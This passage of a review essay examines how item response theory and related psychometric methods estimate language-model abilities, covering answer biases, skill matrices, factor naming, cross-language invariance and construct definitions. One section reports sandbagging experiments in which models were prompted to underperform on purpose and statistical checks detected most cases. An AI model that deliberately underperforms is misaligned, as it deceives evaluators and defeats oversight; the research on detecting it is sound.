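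They then ranked the language models with and without their average answer effect. Their main example compares a version of Phi-3-mini, a small language model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a much larger one trained to reason before answering. Phi got 3,253 items right, 14 more than DeepSeek, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right.

| | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| θ | −0.62 | 3.89 |
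| Average distance from the items | 2.71 | 4.81 |
| Average answer effect | 0.84 | −1.30 |
| Score with the answer effect | −2.49 | −2.22 |
| Score without the answer effect | −3.32 | −0.92 |
| Rank with the answer effect | 396 | 344 |
| Rank without the answer effect | 814 | 97 |

The average answer effect depends on where the analyst sets zero, so it does not establish that Phi owes its position to a preference for certain answers, or that DeepSeek is far more able than its accuracy suggests. Luo and colleagues make each language model's 41 effects add up to zero, which gives every answer equal weight. Seventeen of these answers are numbers that occur only in Object Counting, a task with 4% of the items.

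Under this rule, a difference in skill can appear as an answer effect. Suppose a language model has no preference for any answer but does 1 logit better on counting than on everything else. Its effects will be +0.59 for each number and −0.41 for each other answer, which average −0.37 over all the items. Leaving out the answer effect then raises its score by 0.37 logits, as if a bias had lowered it.

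DeepSeek's results partly fit this pattern. Its average answer effect is +1.39 in Object Counting and negative in all 23 other tasks. In Web of Lies, where "Yes" and "No" are almost equally common, the average is −2.12. If DeepSeek simply leaned towards one of the two answers, one effect would rise and the other would fall, so the average would be close to zero.

An analyst could equally well weight each answer by its number of items. The average answer effect would then be zero for every language model, and θ would absorb the difference without changing any predicted probabilities. Leaving out the answer effect would change no ranks, so Phi would stay at 396 and DeepSeek at 344. Under the second version of the formula, which has 123 effects, leaving it out ranks Phi 615th and DeepSeek 229th. Phi's move to 814 and DeepSeek's to 97 therefore reflect the scoring rule more than how far response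 sets distort the leaderboard.

Luo and colleagues don't present the adjusted ranking as the true one. They checked a similar adjustment on 17 of the language models from the follow-up by comparing the ranking from label scoring with the ranking from text scoring without labels. The adjustment lowered the correlation between the two from 0.98 to 0.88. They argue that anyone who prefers one ranking has to state what it is for, such as predicting performance under the procedure that users will face. If users will ask yes-or-no questions with the same prompt, a model's lean towards "Yes" is part of the performance they will get.

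### Differences that remain after the adjustment

The map captures more than answer effects. In a separate analysis of 100 language models, Luo and colleagues hid about 10% of the answers and predicted them from the rest. They measured the errors with log loss, which is lower when the predictions give the actual results a higher probability. Adding the map to a formula that already included answer effects for each task reduced the log loss from 0.354 to 0.332, which is like raising the typical probability of the actual result from 70% to 72%.

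Some of the remaining pattern probably reflects differences in skills. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two language models with 70 billion parameters, differ by only seven correct answers on BBH, but OpenBuddy is better at ordering adjectives and Smaug is better at a logical deduction task. Similarity between related models may also contribute, because the answers of one fine-tuned version help to predict those of another. The test covered only new combinations of the same language models and items, so it doesn't show that the map would help with new models or items.

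### Consequences for ability estimates

The answers used to estimate θ reflect response sets (tendencies to answer a certain way whatever the question) as well as skills. On Web of Lies, calme's advantage over BgGPT is evidence about solving puzzles only if BgGPT always answers "Yes" because it can't solve them. No psychological definition of logical reasoning would include a preference for the word "Yes", so this preference is construct-irrelevant variance in the terms of the *Standards*.

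Researchers can try to separate these tendencies from θ when they estimate it. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the probabilities that 189 language models gave to every option of 31,554 questions. Its statistical model includes three tendencies besides ability: preferring certain option positions, spreading or concentrating probability among the options, and falling back on a pattern of guessing when a question is hard. The paper compares the resulting ranking of 48 language models with people's preferences between answers to open-ended questions. The rank correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for accuracy and 0.77 for θ from a similar statistical model without the three tendencies.

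This suggests that response tendencies can distort θ considerably, but it doesn't show how much each one matters. Fei and colleagues don't report a ranking that leaves out only position preference, and leaving it out reduced their accuracy in predicting right and wrong answers only slightly, from 84.0% to 83.8%.

The distortion also depends on which language models researchers test and how. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the MMLU questions four times, with the correct answer always first, then always second, and so on. The accuracy of the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by 21 percentage points between positions, averaged over four ways of prompting. For seven larger language models, including GPT-5.2, the average variation was between 4 and 8 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to position when it reasoned at length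 before answering. The leaderboard's language models, many of them small, could not reason before answering BBH questions, so response sets probably affect their results more than those of newer language models that reason first.

A researcher who wants to interpret θ as reasoning could write two versions of each puzzle that require the same steps but have opposite answers, such as "Does Ana tell the truth?" and "Does Ana lie?". A language model that solves the puzzle will get both right, while one that always answers "Yes" will get only one right. Giving credit only when both answers are right would lower BgGPT's score to zero and leave a reliable solver's score almost unchanged.

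## Attempts to state what the estimated abilities are

Correcting θ for a tendency to answer "Yes" improves the estimate but doesn't give it a meaning. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 each try to give it one by adding something the usual formulas lack.

### Listing the skills each question needs

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) replaced the single θ with 35 mathematical abilities. Twenty-two are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials and probability, and 13 are thinking processes, such as breaking a problem into parts. They estimated these abilities for 41 language models using 2,599 mathematics questions from the benchmarks MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH500, whose 500 problems require written answers.

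The method relies on an item-by-skill matrix, which psychometricians call a Q-matrix. It has a row for each question, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever a question needs a skill. For example:

| Question | Number operations | Probability | Plane geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| How likely are two heads in two coin tosses? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A right triangle has legs of 3 and 4. How long is the third side? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

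Zhang and colleagues used a language model to suggest skills and fill in the matrix. Experts reviewed the full list of skills and checked a random 10% of the labels. The statistical model then compares ability with difficulty for each skill k:

x_k = q_k × (a_k − d_k) × discrimination

Here a_k is the language model's ability in the skill, d_k is the question's difficulty in that skill, and q_k is the 1 or 0 from the matrix. A 0 removes the skill from the calculation. A small neural network turns the 35 values into a chance of success and is built so that a higher ability never lowers that chance.

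The matrix gives each number an intended meaning before anyone looks at the answers, so the results can show that the meaning is wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked the meanings by correlating each estimated ability with accuracy on the questions that need it. The correlation exceeded 0.7 in all three benchmarks for nine abilities, and in at least two benchmarks for 18. They call this criterion validity, but they had estimated the abilities from the same answers, so the check shows little more than that the statistical model reproduces the data it was fitted to.

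Comparing estimates from different benchmarks is a better test because the questions differ. For the 19 abilities with more than ten questions in every benchmark, the median correlation between two benchmarks' estimates of the same ability was 0.66. But a general factor could also produce this correlation. If strong models are better at everything, estimates of geometry ability from one benchmark will correlate with estimates of probability ability from another. The results support the labels only if estimates of the same ability correlate more strongly across benchmarks than estimates of different abilities do, and Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

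They also predicted answers to new questions and calculated the AUC of the predictions separately for each language model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average for a model was between 0.80 and 0.89 within a benchmark, and between 0.77 and 0.86 when the abilities came from a different benchmark. Results were similar in physics, chemistry and computer science, at 0.77 to 0.79.

The main alternatives necessarily scored exactly 0.50, because each gave a model the same chance of success on every new question. One used the model's overall accuracy, so a model with 70% accuracy got a 70% chance on every new question. The other used a single θ and gave every new question the same difficulty. A fairer alternative would predict each new question from the average success of all the language models on questions with the same labels. If calculus questions are hard for all the models,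 this would predict well without an ability profile for any individual model.

Some of the labels also look wrong. The matrix links none of the 2,599 questions to "procedure execution", which means carrying out computational steps accurately, although it links 765 of them to number operations. It also links none to "procedure construction", so the data contain no information about these two of the 35 abilities. Several others have only one or two questions per benchmark.

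### Naming factors after fitting

Researchers who don't fix the skills in advance have to name them after seeing the results. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this with eight safety benchmarks, which test behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. They collected the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions, estimated an ability for each benchmark, and applied factor analysis to those abilities. Three factors explained 77% of the variation between models, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They say they "eyeballed" the loadings to choose these names, which need more validation.

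Refusal strictness has good support. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward models for refusing harmful requests, and they ranked the models almost identically. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests instead of refusing them, and its results correlated negatively with the other two. Suppose two models behave as follows:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Score for refusing | Score for answering |
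|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 95 | 40 |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 |

Model A is stricter but worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. If the factor were skill at recognising harm, models with more of it would tend to do well on both kinds of benchmark. The negative correlation instead fits a general readiness to refuse, which is more like a tendency to answer "No" than an ability.

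The other names depend more on the method. Estimating one ability for each benchmark assumes that no question draws on two abilities. Rivera and colleagues point out that if a question about harm also rewarded truthfulness, the estimate would mix the two and could distort the factors.

Their experiments with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) raise a problem with calling θ an "ability". A single θ reflects how a model performs on the test, so a low value can mean that the model can't answer correctly or that it is underperforming deliberately. When they prompted models to do badly on certain categories of question, the answers often looked inconsistent, and a statistical check caught 90% of the cases. A model that did worse on everything looked like an ordinary model with lower ability, but comparing it with its own earlier results caught 84% of these cases.

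Ai2, an AI research institute, developed BenchMIRT to find several abilities directly from individual questions. Wiggers reports in *BenchMIRT* that Ai2 used the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 identified the two dominant dimensions as safety and general reasoning.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. All 16 test reasoning or safety, so the two dimensions match the division that Ai2 started with. The result is evidence that the two groups of questions rank models differently. It is weaker evidence that the second dimension is reasoning, because factual knowledge or model size could also raise scores across many reasoning benchmarks.

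Statistical models with several abilities also share a weakness of the LSIRM map, since an analyst can rotate their axes without changing any prediction. With two abilities, the formula is

P(correct) = logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where d is the question's easiness. Suppose a model has abilities of 2 and 1, and a question has discriminations of 1 and 0, so it depends only on the first ability. The weighted sum is 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the abilities to 0.71 and 2.12 and both discriminations to 0.71. The sum is still 2, but the question now depends equally on both abilities. An analyst therefore has to choose a rotation before naming anything.

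Fixing in advance which questions belong to which factor removes this freedom. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, first fits one to ten unlabeled dimensions and notes that these "do not by themselves name the constructs". It then specifies factors from theory and tests whether they account for the improvement in predicting answers left out of the fitting. It also estimates how strongly the specified factors correlate, since giving two factors separate names makes no practical difference if they correlate almost perfectly.

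### Explaining why questions are hard

Researchers usually name a factor based on what its questions have in common or what else it correlates with. The psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished this kind of evidence from evidence about the processes behind the answers. She called a test's correlations with other measures its nomothetic span, and those processes its construct representation. A vocabulary test and a reasoning test might have a similar span because both predict school grades, but draw on different processes.

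One way to study the processes behind a model's answers is to predict which questions will be hard. Suppose a problem's difficulty is 0.5 times its number of steps. A model with θ = 2 then has an even chance of solving a four-step problem. Its θ would correspond to a number of steps, which it does not when difficulty is only estimated from past answers.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tried this with all 14,042 MMLU questions. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, then predicted it from nine measures of the question's text, including word rarity, the share of words that belong to names, and a score for the longest chain of logical operations. The table shows how much of the variation in difficulty each set of predictors explained in questions not used in the fitting. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering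 and mathematics.

| Predictor | All questions | STEM | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Nine text measures | 3.3% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Numerical representation of the question and options | 12.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| Subject alone | 13.5% | 12.5% | 12.0% |

On the full set of MMLU questions, the nine measures explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Paquin and Jain point out that similar studies of human tests explain 10% to 30%, but only with questions of one kind, whereas MMLU has 57 subjects. Even so, a question's subject alone predicts its difficulty better than all nine measures together.

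These figures make Zhang and colleagues' results surprising. If text predicts 13% of the variation in difficulty, the AUC for a model that gets half the questions right should be about 0.7 at most. Zhang and colleagues also used labels derived from the text, yet their AUCs on new questions were above 0.8. Their labels may capture difficulty much better than a general-purpose representation of the text does, especially in mathematics, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

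Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts, combined with a separate ability, reasoning. Part of their evidence is a statistical model with one ability for STEM questions and another for the rest. They emphasise that the correlation between the two abilities, 0.965, is below 1. But the abilities share 93% of their variation, and two arbitrary groups of subjects would also correlate at slightly less than 1. Using two abilities improved the predictions of 703,696 answers left out of the fitting. The improvement was statistically clear, but equivalent only to raising the typical probability of the actual result from 70.00% to 70.02%.

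STEM is also a poor proxy for reasoning. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that college biology, a STEM subject, requires a lot of recall and that formal logic, which MMLU's designers put outside STEM, requires inference. Their measure of logical chains is not much better. On GSM8K, it correlated at only 0.155 with the number of calculation steps after they controlled for length. On the MATH benchmark, it did not track human difficulty ratings. They cite more direct evidence from MMLU-Pro's developers, who found that asking models to reason step by step did not improve MMLU scores but greatly improved MMLU-Pro scores.

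Paquin and Jain report that several of their other results weaken under stricter checks. They tested whether the nine measures predict difficulty differently in STEM and other subjects. The evidence of a difference was overwhelming when they treated every question as independent, but became marginal (p = 0.060) once they allowed for similarities among questions in the same subject. Only one measure, the share of words in names, clearly differed after all corrections. They also found that 11 of the 50 best models on MMLU as a whole fell out of the top 50 on STEM questions, but arbitrary groups of 19 subjects produced the same amount of change.

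They also found that long logical chains seemed to lower stronger models' scores more, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the effect of chain length. Simulated data without this effect gave −0.90, because lucky guesses keep weak models' scores from falling far. A formula that allows for guessing reduced the effect to about two percentage points for a typical difference in chain length and ability. They also tried to estimate difficulty and its causes in a single statistical model, but rejected the results because two of the estimated differences between STEM and other subjects changed sign when they ran the computation for longer.

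### Checking whether questions work the same way in other languages

If a test measures mathematical ability, translating it should not change which problems are hard. This is a case of measurement invariance, the property that a test relates to an ability in the same way under different conditions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested for this invariance in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using two translated benchmarks. They gave 102 language models 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 MMLU questions in seven languages, then estimated the item parameters separately in each language.

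The table shows the average rank correlation of the parameters between two languages. A correlation of 1 means that the questions have the same order in both.

| Parameter | Mathematics problems | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, one-parameter model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Chance of a lucky guess, three-parameter model | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination, two- and three-parameter models | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

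Question difficulty carries over between languages moderately well, but discrimination hardly does. Within a language, discriminations estimated from two halves of the models agreed strongly, so estimation error is not the main reason. This affects what θ means because the two-parameter model weights each question by its discrimination. An English θ and a Swahili θ can depend mostly on different questions, even when one set of questions is a translation of the other.

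Dhar and colleagues also looked for individual questions whose difficulty changed with language. The zero point of each scale is arbitrary, so they first aligned the scales using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. Difficulty then shifted significantly relative to English for 48.3% of the mathematics problems they tested and 31.8% of the MMLU questions. The average shift was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in MMLU. An increase in difficulty of 1.14 logits lowers a model's chance of success from 50% to 24%. The highest rates of significant shifts were 69% on MMLU, for Swahili, and 63% in mathematics, for Swahili and Telugu.

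A shift doesn't show whether the translation is poor, the wording is unusual, or the models know too little of the language. Lining up the scales would also hide a problem that made every question equally harder in Swahili, because the method would record it as lower ability in Swahili.

A benchmark can rank models consistently in several languages even though many of its questions work differently from one language to another. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the mathematics problems using item parameters from one language, then ranked models in another language. The rankings correlated at about 0.95 with those from all the problems, but a random selection of problems gave about the same correlation. On MMLU, the correlation was 0.88 with the one-parameter item response model and 0.73 with the three-parameter one. The language models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger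 ones may be less sensitive to the language.

Invariance can also fail between families of language models. Paquin and Jain found that between 30% and 45% of MMLU questions were noticeably easier or harder for Yi, Mixtral or Solar models than for Llama models of similar overall ability. Related models probably account for some of this, since the study's 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

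### Defining a capability before estimating it

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, start with a definition and derive the estimate from it. They define a model's true performance on a question as its average over all the natural ways of asking that question. An answer to one version is then

result = true performance + effect of the wording + random error

The effects of wording are assumed to average zero over all natural versions of a question. If a model answers 14 of 20 versions correctly, its true performance on that question is about 0.7, but a benchmark with only one version records 0 or 1. A benchmark with many questions would average out these errors if the effects of wording were independent. But if the author writes every question in the same style, that style can raise or lower the whole score. No amount of data in that style can separate its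 effect from true performance, because adding 0.1 to one and subtracting 0.1 from the other leaves the predicted results unchanged.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open-weight models on eight tasks, comparing each model's score under the original wording of a task with its scores under a range of alternatives. The original wording gave a biased score in 38 of the 56 comparisons, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. The direction varied between models, so a leaderboard based on the original wording could put them in the wrong order. Two larger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, were less sensitive to wording, with a bias of up to 8 points.

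Researchers can check an estimate defined this way by using a second, independent set of rewordings. If the average isn't about the same, the estimate is wrong or the first set was too narrow. Researchers also have to decide which changes are natural. Jo and Wilson discuss changes to the instructions, the question and the order of the answer options. A preference for option A counts as part of the capability unless the order of the options is varied, which reduces the effect of that preference.

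They do not claim to have established construct validity, which they call a crucial open issue. Their definition specifies what counts as performance on a set of questions, but not why those questions are a good test of, say, scientific reasoning. They also note that their estimates of ability and difficulty apply to a particular benchmark and set of models.

### Borrowing concepts from human psychology

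Freiesleben would take the missing definition from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which he says is widely regarded as the best-supported framework of human abilities. It has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a logic puzzle, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed, are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top. The theory specifies which tasks belong to reasoning and which other abilities should rise with it.

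Freiesleben's main argument is that a technical definition of reasoning, however precise, will mislead people if it departs from the word's ordinary meaning. Someone who reads that a model reasons well will expect roughly what they would expect of a person who reasons well. Freiesleben accepts that applying a theory of human abilities to language models is a substantial assumption. He expects that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models than in people, in which case researchers would have to revise the theory, and with it the meaning of the word.

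Kearns argues that transferring a whole theory of human abilities to language models "top-down" is misguided and would distort the theory. People do not learn from training data that may contain the test questions, and no scaling law predicts a person's performance from their size. He argues that researchers should instead work "bottom-up" from models' results, including the effect of size.

Both differences are real, but they are better arguments for changing the tests than for abandoning the concepts. Researchers can write new questions to avoid contamination, and they can include the language model's size in the statistical model, as Kearns does. Neither difference shows that "reasoning" must mean something else when applied to a language model.

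Kearns names his own factors using the same vocabulary. He associates the first with simple counting, parsing formulas and detecting sentiment, the second with reasoning steps and intuitions about meaning, and the third with reasoning over many steps while keeping track of changes. He chose these descriptions after seeing which tasks loaded on each factor. A bottom-up approach like this still leaves open what the words mean. Kearns acknowledges that relating the factors to theories of cognition would require a confirmatory analysis, in which the researcher specifies the structure in advance.

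Ilić and Gignac's failed attempt to sort 12 tests into human abilities is better support for Freiesleben's position. Twelve tests are too few to settle the matter, but this kind of evidence should decide it. The human theory is most useful for making predictions that can fail. For example, it implies that reasoning and working memory should rise together, and Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that in some models they don't. If that result holds with better tests, calling a high score "reasoning" without qualification would lead people to expect a working memory that the model lacks.

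### Definitions that do not come from psychology

A construct can be well defined without being psychological. One example is Jo and Wilson's true performance. Another is Takayama and Shimizu's definition of ability as performance within one benchmark domain and one evaluation procedure. A researcher could combine the two and define a construct as "the share of grade-school word problems that a model solves in English, without tools, averaged over natural rewordings". Other researchers could measure this share and check whether an earlier estimate was wrong, without agreeing on whether the model reasons.

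Refusal strictness could also become a construct of this kind. Rivera and colleagues could define it as the rate at which a model refuses a specified range of harmful and harmless requests. The definition would not mention caution or moral judgement, and any claim that these explain the refusals would be separate.

A narrow definition supports fewer conclusions. The share of word problems a model solves does not show how well it would plan a journey, whereas a well-supported measure of reasoning might. But the narrow definition is enough for someone who needs a model to solve word problems, and a psychological label would add untested expectations.

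### A checklist applied to one ability

The mathematics study is a good case for a checklist because we can derive definite predictions from its labels. The table applies the checklist to probability, one of the 35 abilities.

| Question | Answer for the probability ability |
|---|---|
| What is defined? | The ability to "calculate likelihoods using classical or theoretical models" |
| Which questions represent it? | 38 from MMLU, 189 from MMLU-Pro and 16 from MATH500 |
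| What is predicted? | A model with a high estimate will do better on new probability questions than its other mathematics results suggest |
| What have the researchers tested? | Whether estimates agree with accuracy on the same questions and between benchmarks, and whether the 35 abilities together predict new answers |
| What would count against the interpretation? | Estimates that predict geometry as well as they predict probability, or predictions that remain as good after shuffling the labels |

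The definition is clear enough to start with, although it should also state how probability differs from "combinatorial counting", another of the 35 abilities. The question of what would count against the interpretation needs more work, because the published results fit two different conclusions. Suppose researchers estimate probability from MMLU and correlate it with two abilities estimated from MATH500:

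| Ability estimated from MATH500 | If the label is right | If one general ability explains the results |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Plane geometry | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The first row uses the study's median correlation between benchmarks, and the second row is invented. Only the second row distinguishes the two conclusions, and Zhang and colleagues could calculate it from data they already have. Shuffling the skill labels among the questions and refitting the model would test the AUCs in a similar way.

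Both tests could succeed if a model had memorised many probability problems. The definition doesn't exclude this, because it refers only to calculating likelihoods. Researchers who want the label to mean understanding probability would have to add that to the definition and include problems with an unfamiliar structure.
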